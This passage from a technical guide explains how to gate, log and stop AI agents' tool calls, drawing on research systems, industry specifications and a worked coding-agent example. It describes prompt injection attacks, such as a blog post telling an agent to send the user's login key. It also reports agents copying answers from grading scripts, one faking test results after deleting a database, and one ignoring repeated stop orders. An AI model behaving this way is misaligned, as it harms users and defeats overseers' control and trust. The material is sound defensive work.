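The main drawback of replacing the shell with typed operations is that the agent becomes less flexible. An agent with a shell can search a thousand files, filter the results and count them in one call, even if nobody planned for that task. An agent with typed operations needs several calls, and may not be able to finish if an operation it needs is missing. Mak and colleagues measured the difference on two sets of workplace tasks, using Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On 174 tasks at a simulated software company, agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points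 higher than agents with 60 typed tools. On 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, the gap was 4.8 to 7.4 points. The shell agents also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, which made them cheaper to run.

The gap was widest in software engineering, so it matters for a coding agent. Some of the gap may be due to the particular tools available, because the researchers wrote the software company's catalogue themselves and it did not cover everything the shell could reach. The parser agent's task is also much narrower than a whole company's work, so a short list of operations would probably limit it less.

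The same flexibility let agents work in ways the researchers had not intended. During development, some agents with a shell found the scripts that graded their work and copied the answers, while others read the files behind a simulated colleague instead of asking the colleague. The researchers had to block access to the scripts and encrypt the files. These agents had an open-ended tool and a goal, much like the agent at PocketOS, and nobody had attacked them.

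As a compromise, the model can write a short program that may call only the typed tools. Mak and colleagues found that this used fewer tokens than calling the tools one at a time but scored below the shell in every comparison. They recommend a shell when a team can isolate whatever the agent runs, and the restricted programs when security rules require a fixed set of tools. Offering the typed tools alongside an unrestricted shell did not improve scores. It would not simplify the gate either, because the agent could still do everything through the shell.

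The parser team can give the agent both a shell and typed operations. The agent uses the shell inside the sandbox to search, edit and run tests, since these tasks benefit most from flexibility. It pushes branches, opens drafts and requests packages through typed operations, which the harness carries out from outside the sandbox. The harness already keeps the code-host token out of the sandbox, so if the gate overlooks a push in a long shell command, the push fails because the shell has no credential.

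## Rules that depend on the task, the data and earlier actions

Suppose a customer's bug report comes with a data file that crashes the parser. The agent has to read the file to reproduce the crash. It may push a short report on the cause to its own branch, where colleagues can see it, but it may not push the customer's file. The policy so far can't enforce this, because it allows the agent to read anything in the working copy and to push anything to its own branch. Refusing either action would stop the agent from doing its job. CARE would not help, because it scores each command separately.

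To decide this case, the gate needs information that isn't in the call. Some of it comes from the task. This job needs one customer's file and one branch, so the gate can refuse access to other customers' files and other branches. Labels that record where data came from would let a rule forbid pushing anything marked as customer data. The gate also needs a record of earlier actions, because the agent might copy the customer's file to `report.txt` and then push the copy. The rule would catch that push only if the copy kept the original file's label.

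### Rules derived from the user's request

Two systems began this line of work. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for rules that combine a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent makes a payment above a set amount, the user has to confirm it. People write these rules in advance for each kind of deployment. *Progent* (2025) aims to limit an agent to the tool calls its current task needs. A team can write the rules by hand or have a language model generate them from the user's request. After a tool call, the model checks whether the result calls for different rules and, if so, rewrites them.

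These updates let the agent continue when a task turns out to need another file or tool. They are also a risk, because the model that can change the policy reads the result, which may contain injected text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's reliance on prompt engineering at this step and recommends a separate model that evaluates each update in isolation from the agent. It also warns that writing the rules by hand, without a model, is error-prone.

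*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by deriving the rules once, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model receives the user's request and lists the sites, file paths and commands that the task needs, along with some to forbid. The user can correct the lists before they take effect. A fixed set of baseline rules, such as a ban on opening saved login keys, applies to every task, and no derived rule can override it. For each later call, the gate extracts the command, paths and destinations. It refuses the call if any are on a forbidden list, allows it if all are on permitted lists, and otherwise asks the user.

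In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of three blog posts. The rules derived for this task allow access to the blog's address and the folder for the summary, but forbid shell commands. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's login key to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The gate blocks this for two separate reasons: the task's rules forbid shell commands, and the baseline rules forbid opening the key. The agent then writes the summary as asked.

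Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models on six collections of attacks. Three collections put hostile text in material such as web pages and documents. The models resisted at least 92.78% of these attacks without ClawGuard, so it could add little. The other three hid instructions in skills or MCP tools, where they can look like part of the tool's normal use. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented across the five models from 56.67% to 86.67% for skills, and from 62.10% to 89.50% and 75.86% to 94.21% in the two MCP collections.

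On ordinary web, operating-system and coding tasks, agents kept 87.4% of their usual success when the researchers refused every request for approval. They kept 95.1% when the researchers allowed up to three approvals per task. Token use rose by about 5%. The researchers also refused every request in the attack tests, so 87.4% is the figure to compare with the attack results. A user who grants approvals will get more work done but may also approve an attack.

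### When the derived rules are wrong

Derived rules, like handwritten ones, can be too narrow or too broad. Zhao and colleagues found signs of both problems, mostly with weaker models. With no approvals, agents using DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of their usual success, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5.4, probably because stronger models derive more precise rules. In a test of suspicious skills from a public repository, ClawGuard raised the weakest model's protection against data theft from 41% to only 67%. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the derived rules treated harmful actions as part of the task. Users could catch such mistakes when they review the rules, but only if they read closely.

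Even a perfect model cannot derive a rule from information that the request doesn't contain. Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks on agents with tools. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded, twelve involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the payee's account, so the derived rules could not restrict the payment to it, and the agent paid an account that the injected text supplied. Similarly, a request to fix a crash doesn't name the function that causes it, so the derived rules would have to permit edits to most of the project.

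Some attacks don't need a forbidden action. One skill in the ClawGuard tests contained an instruction to skip the review of any environmentally friendly website and give it a high score. An agent that followed this instruction would give the user a false result while using only permitted tools.

### Checking calls against structured records

A gate can partly make up for a vague request by checking how the agent obtained each argument. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of records, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. One record might show whether a payee's account came from the user, a tool result or untrusted text. Another might show whether the action sends data outside. Code computes most of the records, but a language model fills in those that require interpretation, including where an argument came from.

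The gate then applies three kinds of rules. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request requires. Hard invariants, such as a ban on sending data to a target taken from injected text, apply to every task. Procedural obligations cover uncertain cases, such as an argument the model made up, and can require approval before the call goes ahead. The gate can therefore accept an account number from a bill if the agent found it through an earlier permitted step that the task required.

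A model proposes these rules before deployment, using tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that got through. A program called a solver then searches every possible combination of record values for one that the rules would permit but a security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If it finds none, the rules meet the requirements for all possible records, but the records themselves may still be inaccurate. For example, if hostile text misleads the model into recording an attacker's account as the user's choice, the gate will apply the rules to that false record.

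The main tests used ten rounds of revision and human review. The table shows results for agents using DeepSeek-v4-pro. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which agents often have to find the right target in outside material.

| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
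| None | 6.1% | 87.8% | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| Progent | 0.8% | 81.6% | 1.4% | 21.7% |
| ActGov | 0% | 75.5% | 0.7% | 60.0% |

ActGov's advantage is largest on AgentDyn, where requests often don't name the target. On AgentDojo, Progent let the agent finish more tasks with this model, but fewer with the other three models tested.

The policies did not transfer well. When Zhang and colleagues applied the policy built for AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks. With the AgentDyn policy on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A team would therefore have to repeat much of the preparation when its tools or tasks change. The main results may also somewhat overstate how well the policies work, because the researchers split the tests by task-attack pair, so the same task could appear in both the preparation and the final test. Human review probably matters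 too. With no review, less data and five rounds of revision, completion on AgentDyn ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%, depending on which model wrote the rules. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the checks took or how much they cost.

### Following data through earlier actions

The customer's file also requires the gate to remember what the agent has done with it. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use a similar case. A company's inventory, `servers.csv`, is sensitive. The agent may read it for local checks, and it may upload a status report, `report.txt`, to an outside site. It proposes three commands:

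| Command | Label of `report.txt` beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Public | Allow, and change the label to Sensitive |
| Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Deny |

The two uploads are the same command, so a rule that looks only at the command must allow both or refuse both. Tether's rule uses the file's label instead:

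```
allow upload of f only if σ(f) ⊑ Public
```

Here σ(f) is the current label of file f, and ⊑ means "no more sensitive than". A copy gets the original's label, so this one rule works however many times the agent copies the inventory. A copy of a public template is also public, so the agent can still upload it.

To detect copies, Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and records the program's requests to the operating system. It holds network requests until it has checked them. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent; otherwise it discards them. This method also detects copying done inside a Python script, even though the copying might not be visible in the text of the command.

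A gate that has only a log of past tool calls can't apply the same rule exactly. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about earlier actions. If the agent copies files with a typed tool, the log records the source and destination, and a rule can block uploads of anything copied from `servers.csv`. With a general shell tool, the log holds only the command's text. The rule has to match that text, so it misses the same copy if the command is written differently.

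Chains of copies are a problem even with typed tools, because Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copy-like actions. With m such actions and chains of up to k copies, it needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 39 when m and k are both 3. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless uploads.

Tether has to approximate too. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even if it did not. The full policy also gives the agent's context a label, T, because the model could retype something it has read. Reading a file raises T to the file's label if that is more sensitive. The rule for uploads then becomes:

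```
allow upload of f only if T ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ Public
```

The symbol ⊔ means the more sensitive of two labels. This makes the parser case harder than it first appeared, because when a test reads the customer's file and prints an error, Tether counts the file as part of the agent's context. It would then refuse to send the harmless report too. The team would need a person to check the report and lower its label, a step called declassification. Sistla and colleagues left this step out because their tests didn't need it, but they say it would be easy to add.

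In a test that replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Seventeen of those 74 involved reads of sensitive files, for example by a search that opened every file on the machine. The classifier from Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions. When given Tether's policy to follow, the classifier stopped only 3.5% of the harmless sessions but missed about one attack in nine.

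The perfect score covers only sessions in which Tether could trace and model every action. Tether can refuse background processes and database queries outright, but it can't yet follow data through them. It also can't recognise a malicious edit to a file that the agent is allowed to change. According to the paper, 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require that kind of judgement about content. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark recordings, so it may do worse on new work. A replay measures how often Tether would interrupt an agent, but not whether the agent would recover and finish the task.

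Tether's policy has 24 rules, plus labels and lists of permitted hosts and paths that depend on the task. The researchers proved seven properties of it in the proof-checking language Lean, including that secret data never reaches an outside host. Like ActGov's proof, theirs assumes that the gate's record of events is accurate. Attack tests found gaps in the tracing, and closing them reduced an attacking agent's success rate from 40% to 0% over three versions. The tracing also slowed the experiments. The labels have no effect outside the machine unless the receiving system supports a standard for carrying them.

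### Compiling a written policy

Many companies already have suitable rules in writing, such as an airline's conditions for cancelling a booking. NOMOS, the system that Yu and colleagues built, turns such a document into a gate in four steps:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should restrict. The model does this five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
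3. Code checks whether each rule can work. For example, it rejects a rule that depends on an argument its tool doesn't have.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from.

After this, the gate makes every decision without a model. It also keeps some history. For example, if a customer confirms a booking but the attempt fails, the gate requires a new confirmation before the agent tries again, because the first attempt used up the old one.

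The checks in the third step found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for a simulated airline and 13% of those for a simulated shop. In a separate test with all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

Violations fell less in the shop than in the airline setting described earlier. The share of the shop's data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, and more than half of the remaining violations involved two policy clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. A missing rule causes no error, so a team should compare the compiled rules with the policy document clause by clause.

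In the airline, the share of sessions that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. An improper cancellation would have made the task fail anyway, so refusing it gave the agent a chance to correct itself. The agent also made 116 changes instead of 353. In the shop, overall task completion hardly changed.

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS against prompt injection in AgentDojo's four simulated settings. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each setting.

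| Setting | Attacks that succeeded without the gate | With the gate | Ordinary tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office chat | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Email, files and calendar | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The gate blocked the most ordinary work in the office chat because, as in the earlier example, the agent often has to find its targets by reading. It blocks less of the ordinary work in banking, where the customer usually names the payee or has paid them before. But in the bill-paying task where Progent failed, NOMOS protected the money by refusing the legitimate payment as well.

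A compiled rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it implements. In the travel setting, the written policy allowed only calendar events that the user had requested, but the rule checked only that the user had requested some change, so an injected event got through. In banking, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker, but in 8 of 288 attacked sessions the agent sent money to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy permitted.

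The NOMOS gate takes about three microseconds to make a decision, and compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls. A checker that used a language model for each decision made 347 calls over 250 sessions and lengthened the sessions by 74%, with no significant difference in task completion. Most of the work of using NOMOS is in preparation, because someone has to define the list of conditions and write code to evaluate each one.

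### When the added machinery is worth its upkeep

How much these systems help depends partly on the model. Without a defense, AgentDojo attacks succeeded at most 3.1% of the time in the ClawGuard tests and at most 6.9% in the ActGov tests. In the NOMOS tests, which used a small open model, they succeeded 46.5% of the time in banking. A team whose model already resists most injected text has less to gain from these systems, but they may still cause ordinary tasks to fail.

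Deriving rules from each request makes sense for a general assistant whose tasks vary too much for a fixed policy, provided that users usually name the files, sites or people involved. The parser agent does only one kind of job, so its ordinary policy already sets the scope of the task. Compiling a written policy into rules suits a company that has a detailed policy and typed tools. Tracking labels is most useful when an agent often moves both sensitive and public files but doesn't need to read the sensitive ones.

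All of these systems need maintenance as files, tools and tasks change, which can take considerable work. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

The parser team can handle the customer's file with one extra rule and a single remembered fact. The harness keeps customers' files outside the sandbox and copies one in only through a typed operation, so it has a reliable record of the event. The new rule uses that record:

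```
who:        parser-agent
tool:       push, or open pull request
arguments:  any that the policy otherwise allows
state:      the harness copied in a customer's file this session
decision:   ask
reason:     The change may contain customer data
```

This rule takes priority over the general permission to push. The developer reads the change and approves it if it contains only the fix and the report. The rule will delay some harmless pushes, but Tether would also need a person's check in these sessions, because the test output brings the file into the agent's context. M. Lind also has to decide whether the customer's data may go to the model provider, since the earlier threat model accepted only the disclosure of source code. If customers' files start to arrive every day, it would be better for a colleague to replace each one with a small invented file that causes the same crash, so that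 the agent never receives the original.

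## Where the rules are enforced and what must stand behind them

The harness can apply the rule about customers' files because it copied those files in. The code host has no record of that, so it can't apply the rule, but it can block every unreviewed merge, including attempts that bypass the harness. A team therefore has to choose where to enforce each rule, based on what information is available there and who could avoid the check or switch it off.

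### Five enforcement points

Suppose injected text leads the parser agent to attempt a merge. A harness hook (code that runs before each tool call) can use the developer's request to determine that the task was only to open a draft. A gateway in front of the tools receives the merge operation and its arguments, but gets the developer's request only if the harness passes it on. The operating system can detect that a program has opened a connection, and a network filter receives the connection's destination. The code host receives the request to merge and the identity of the account that sent it.

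*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares hooks, gateways and operating-system monitors in this way. The table also covers the network and the target service.

| Enforcement point | Information available | What gets past it | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The request, the conversation and each proposed call | Tools connected without the hook; whatever a permitted program does once it starts | The developer, or the agent if it can edit the harness's settings |
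| Gateway in front of tools | Tool names, arguments and results | Shell commands, local files and direct connections | Whoever runs the gateway, or anyone who gives the agent another route |
| Operating system | Files, processes and connections that a monitored program opens | Harmful uses of permitted files and connections; programs on other machines | The machine's administrator, who may be the developer |
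| Network | Destinations and the amount of data | Harmful requests to permitted destinations; damage on the machine itself | The network's administrator |
| Target service | The exact request, the account and the state of the resource | Harm elsewhere; requests that the account may make but the task doesn't need | The service's administrator, or the agent if its credential covers settings |

A hook cannot track an action after a permitted command starts another program. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites NVIDIA guidance that application-level controls are insufficient for this reason. The operating system can still limit the new program. Errico considers this layer the hardest enforcement point to bypass, because a program could escape its limits only through a flaw in the kernel (the core of the operating system) or by running outside the monitored environment. But the kernel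 handles low-level requests, such as opening a file, and cannot distinguish sending an email from querying a database. Rules that depend on that difference need another enforcement point.

Hooks also depend on the harness to call them. Errico treats the software around the model as potentially compromised, yet accepts a hook inside that software as sufficient by itself. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a bug or a malicious extension could run a tool without calling the hook. Uchibeke describes a similar hook but says explicitly that the harness must call it correctly and that the hook offers no protection if the harness is compromised.

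A customer has fewer ways to enforce rules on a hosted agent such as Microsoft Copilot, which runs on the vendor's machines. Errico proposes that vendors call a hook before each action and wait for the customer's decision. The customer would write the policy but have to trust the vendor to apply it. Without such a hook, the customer can still set limits in the services the agent calls.

### Placing a control close to the effect

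OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, payment systems should enforce spending limits, and repositories should block unsafe changes. A control placed there can cover different routes to the same effect. The parser agent could attempt a merge through a typed operation, a shell command or a script, and a rule in the harness would have to recognise each one. All three reach the code host as a merge request, so one branch rule covers them, and it covers other agents too.

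The target service often lacks the information to check whether an action belongs to the task, though. In the invoice example, the payment system could cap the amount, but it had no record that renewing a subscription was outside the agent's job. A rule that depends on the task has to run in a component that has that information, usually the harness or a gateway. The parser team restricts merging at both the gate and the code host, so the code host still protects the main branch if the gate misses an attempt.

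### Keeping decisions, policies and logs out of the agent's reach

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard lists 191 testable requirements at three levels. OWASP has released version 1.0 and recommends at least the second level for most production systems. A working draft of the standard's chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce every access decision. Model output such as "the user is allowed to do this" must not override the check.

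The model has read the untrusted text, so an injected instruction that can cause it to attempt a merge can probably also cause it to approve one.

Uchibeke tested such a gate in a live contest with a $5,000 bounty. When the gate's policy was permissive, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time. With a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The gate took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision. A policy that refused everything would also have stopped every attack, so a deployer also needs to know how much ordinary work the restrictive policy lets through.

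A second language model can still help with unclear cases. OpenAI treats such a reviewer as advisory and says advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

An external gate offers little protection if the agent can edit the gate's rules. The parser team's sandbox makes the harness's settings read-only, but it is safer still to store the policy outside the working copy, under an account the agent can't use, so that a person has to make any change. If the gate downloads its policy, the *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* draft calls for comparing the download with the approved version.

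Logs need the same protection because they may be the only reliable account of what happened. The Replit agent produced false test results after it deleted the database. An agent short of disk space might also delete log files to make room. The harness can send each record to a separate service, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the fingerprint of each record rₙ includes the one before it:

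```
hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)
```

Altering a record changes its fingerprint and every later one. But someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the chain, or remove the last few records without breaking it. Signing each record with a key the agent can't reach prevents the forgery, and regularly copying the latest fingerprint to another system makes it possible to detect missing records.

### What the gate relies on

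The gate only decides whether an action may start, so other controls have to limit what the action does once it starts. For the parser agent, the most important of these is the sandbox. It has to hide the home folder and stop sandboxed programs from inspecting the harness, which holds the code-host token. The *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* draft also calls for limits on each tool's processing time, memory, disk space and outgoing traffic, and for the system to end any tool that exceeds them.

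The network filter must run outside the sandbox, or code inside could change it. Because the filter usually can't read encrypted traffic, the team also has to limit what each permitted destination accepts. For example, the package mirror should let the sandbox download packages but not upload anything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't publicly indexed, because an attacker can get an agent to put private data into an address.

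Credentials need their own limits in case another control fails. OpenAI describes a two-step process. When a person requests a task, the system issues a task token tied to that person and to the running agent. The harness then exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The model never receives the token or the credential. For the parser agent, the credential allows pushing to the agent's branch and opening a draft.

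The *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* draft adds that the system should check the agent's permissions and the requester's permissions separately, and refuse the action if either is insufficient. `parser-agent` still can't merge, even if J. Hart can. If the agent had access to a confidential repository, a colleague without that access couldn't use the agent to read it.

The gate may also crash, fail to load its policy or time out waiting for another service. It fails closed if it refuses the action in every such case. Errico forbids any mode that skips the policy check, but elsewhere lets the operator of a harness hook choose whether calls go through when the gate is unavailable. Uchibeke lets a gate fail open (allow the action) during development if the log records it. A buyer should therefore test a product by stopping its gate during a session.

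Missing information should also lead to caution. Under Errico's rules, data without a sensitivity label counts as the most sensitive kind, and an action waiting for more information is refused if time runs out. The rules also limit the number of waiting actions, so an agent can't build up an endless queue.

Refusing a command is safe only if doing nothing is safe. The parser agent can stop at any point, and the developer can finish the work by hand. But if an agent has taken a service offline for maintenance, a gate failure could keep the agent from bringing it back. That kind of task needs a recovery step that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a timer that restores the service.

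### What happens after a false allow

Suppose hidden text in a bug report leads the agent to write a harmful test file and run it. The gate allows the command because the policy permits running any of the project's test files. The code then tries to do harm five times, the last on the build server after the agent has opened its draft.

| Attempt | What stops it | What would happen without that layer |
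|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's cloud keys | The sandbox has no access to the home folder | The code would have the keys, and the network filter would have to keep them from leaving |
| Send source code to an outside address | The network filter refuses the destination | Outsiders would get the code |
| Loosen the gating policy | The sandbox makes the settings read-only | Later sessions would run under weaker rules |
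| Push to the main branch | The token is outside the sandbox | The push would still fail, because the token has no access to that branch |
| Use the deployment credentials | The build server withholds them until the maintainer approves | Unreviewed code could reach the live system |

Two of the attempts would face a second layer of defense if the first failed. Each of the other three faces only one, so the team should check the network filter, the read-only settings and the build server's approval step especially carefully.

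The code can still ruin the working copy, and its output, which may contain further instructions, returns to the prompt. If the maintainer approves the draft without noticing the harmful file, the build server will run that file with the deployment credentials.

### Three proposals for a common interface

Harnesses have different kinds of hook, so a company with several agents may have to write the same rule several times. Three specifications published in 2026 try to solve this. Two of them are abbreviated ACS, so using their full names is safer.

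Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight intervention points at which the harness requests a decision: at the start and end of a session, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. The possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny, escalate (refer the action to an approver) and transform (replace the content, for example with a redacted version).

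Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that may not send email outside the company. A settings file specifies one rule to check before a tool call. Two harnesses, one written in Python and the other in JavaScript, load the same file, and both deny a message to an outsider.

The software keeps no memory between checks, so the harness has to supply the relevant history each time. This makes decisions repeatable, but a rule about earlier actions won't work if the harness leaves them out. Errors produce a deny verdict, which the harness still has to enforce. The specification was in public preview in June 2026 as part of Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents, and its details could still change. IBM and KPMG took part in an earlier private preview.

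OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* also defines hooks and portable policies. According to Forkast, the security company Zenity developed it. OWASP announced the donation in September 2026. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May. Before an action runs, a hook sends the tool's name, its arguments, the agent's identity and earlier turns to a separate "guardian agent", which makes the decision. If the guardian is a language model, the team still needs fixed rules for anything that must never happen.

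The standard also covers activity records and a live agent bill of materials. A simple deployment needs only the standard's small mandatory core. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor and is adopting the standard across its products.

Autonomous Action Runtime Management, which Errico published in February 2026, sets requirements for a whole product. Six are mandatory: the product must intercept actions before they run, keep a history of the session, check each action against both the policy and the user's intent, support five decisions, sign its records and link every action to an identity.

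Errico also recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the original request:

```
d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))
```

Here r₀ is the request and aₙ is the current action. The function "embed" turns each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so d is close to 0 when the meanings are similar. Errico prescribes no threshold. The measure would probably work poorly for the parser agent. Merging a pull request is close in meaning to opening one, while reading an unrelated library to find the cause of a crash could look like drift.

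The three specifications use different names for similar decisions:

| Decision | Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) | Agent Control Standard (OWASP) | Autonomous Action Runtime Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the action run | Allow | Permit | Allow |
| Let it run with a warning | Warn | None | None |
| Change it first | Transform | Modify | Modify |
| Ask for approval | Escalate | Ask | Step up |
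| Postpone the decision | None | Defer | Defer |
| Refuse | Deny | Deny | Deny |

In May 2026, the compliance software company Vanta contributed the Autonomous Action Runtime Management specification to the Cloud Security Alliance's AI foundation, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). Errico now co-chairs the Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*. The Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) fits the specification into its wider framework, and peer review of that paper closed in July.

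This specification has the clearest signs of adoption. Claw Times reported in spring 2026 that the specification's website listed 40 "conformant and aligned" companies, and Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway conforms. The count includes both companies that meet the requirements and companies that only support the approach. Neither source shows how many deployments use the specification or how many harmful actions it stops.

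A team with one agent doesn't need to choose among the three specifications yet. It can use its harness's own hook and keep its rules in a plain table, as the parser team does, then translate the table if one becomes widely accepted. A company that runs agents on several harnesses has more to gain from a shared format, but should expect to revise its policies as the specifications change.

### What a decision log must record

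A log must cover permitted actions as well as refusals, because otherwise nobody could find a false allow. OpenAI's minimum is the person who started the work, the agent and its task, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approval, the decision and the result. The *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* draft adds the policy version. A record for the parser agent might read:

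```
time:        14:02:11
requester:   J. Hart
agent:       parser-agent, session 318
task:        fix crash on empty file
action:      merge pull request 412
target:      parser repository, main branch
policy:      version 27, rule 4
decision:    deny
approval:    none
result:      did not run
```

The gate's log needs separate fields for the decision and the result. An allowed action may fail, and if a denied action has taken effect, something has bypassed the gate. The result should come from the target service where possible. The team can also compare the gate's log with the code host's. If the host recorded a push by `parser-agent` that the gate did not, the agent has a route that the gate doesn't cover.

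OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends recording the reason for each decision. It also suggests keeping the model's stated reasoning, which can help reveal a mismatch between its plan and its actions. However, it warns that this reasoning is only generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

Detailed logs can leak the data they are meant to protect. Errico requires the action's parameters in every record, while Microsoft's software leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default. As a compromise, the parser team can log branch names, file paths and destinations but not the contents of customers' files. An investigator can then identify the file involved and request access to it separately.

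### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

The developer needs a control in the harness or the operating system that ends the agent's process whatever the model does. Sending the agent a message is not a reliable way to stop it. Summer Yue ordered OpenClaw to stop three times, and it kept going.

Even then, the work may continue elsewhere. If J. Hart ends the parser agent's session, the build server may still be processing its last push, and anyone who has copied the code-host token can use it until it expires. Revoking the token would solve only the second problem. As OpenAI notes, revocation doesn't stop work that is already under way. The parser team's procedure therefore has four steps:

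1. J. Hart stops the harness and every program in the sandbox.
2. A. Okafor revokes the token and blocks new ones for `parser-agent`.
3. A. Okafor cancels any build jobs that the agent's pushes started.
4. M. Lind confirms that the old token no longer works and that none of the agent's jobs are still running.

If the harness has exchanged a task token for other credentials, the team has to revoke those too or wait for them to expire. Short lifetimes limit the damage from any credential the team overlooks.

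OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that contains the problem, so that other work can continue. It would let automated systems take only containment steps people have approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear incidents to a person. For companies with many agents, the *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* draft calls for a shutdown control that can stop all or a selected group of them within a set time and prevent new ones from starting. Beard confirms in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the released standard includes such kill switches.

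The team should also decide in advance who may restart the agent and under what conditions. For the parser agent, A. Okafor could require an explanation of the incident based on the logs, a repaired working copy and a new token. The team also has to remove the bug report that contained the hidden text, or the agent will read it again in the next session.

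## Who decides when a rule says ask

The parser agent's policy returns "ask" only when the agent tries to add a new package, or tries to push after the harness has copied in a customer's file. The developer's answer protects the project only if the request shows what the action will do and the developer still reads requests closely after approving dozens of harmless ones.

### What an approval request must show

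Many requests show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative requests in 31 of 290 user reports about agents. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

A useful approval request states what the action will do, which resource it affects, where any data will go and whether the action is reversible. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also wanted to know whether an action matched what they had asked for, so the request should repeat the task and its limits.

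Suppose the parser agent has fixed the crash and wants to push its work. A poor request would be:

```
Allow parser-agent to run this command?
git push origin parser-agent/crash-fix
```

A better one would be:

```
Task:         Fix the crash and report its cause.
              Do not push the customer's file.
Effect:       Adds two files to a shared branch and starts the build server
Files:        parser.py (14 lines changed)
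              report.txt (new; 212 of its 230 lines
              also appear in the customer's file)
Destination:  parser repository, visible to 60 colleagues
Undo:         You can delete the branch, but not copies
              that colleagues have already downloaded
```

The second request shows the developer that the agent is about to push the customer's data under another name. The harness can fill in every line from its own records, without relying on the agent's account. Comparing lines would miss data that the agent had reformatted, so the request should also link to the full text of both files. The approval should cover only these versions of the files. If the agent edits the report afterwards, the gate must request approval again.

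In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details help. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of request and asked for 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices.

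| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

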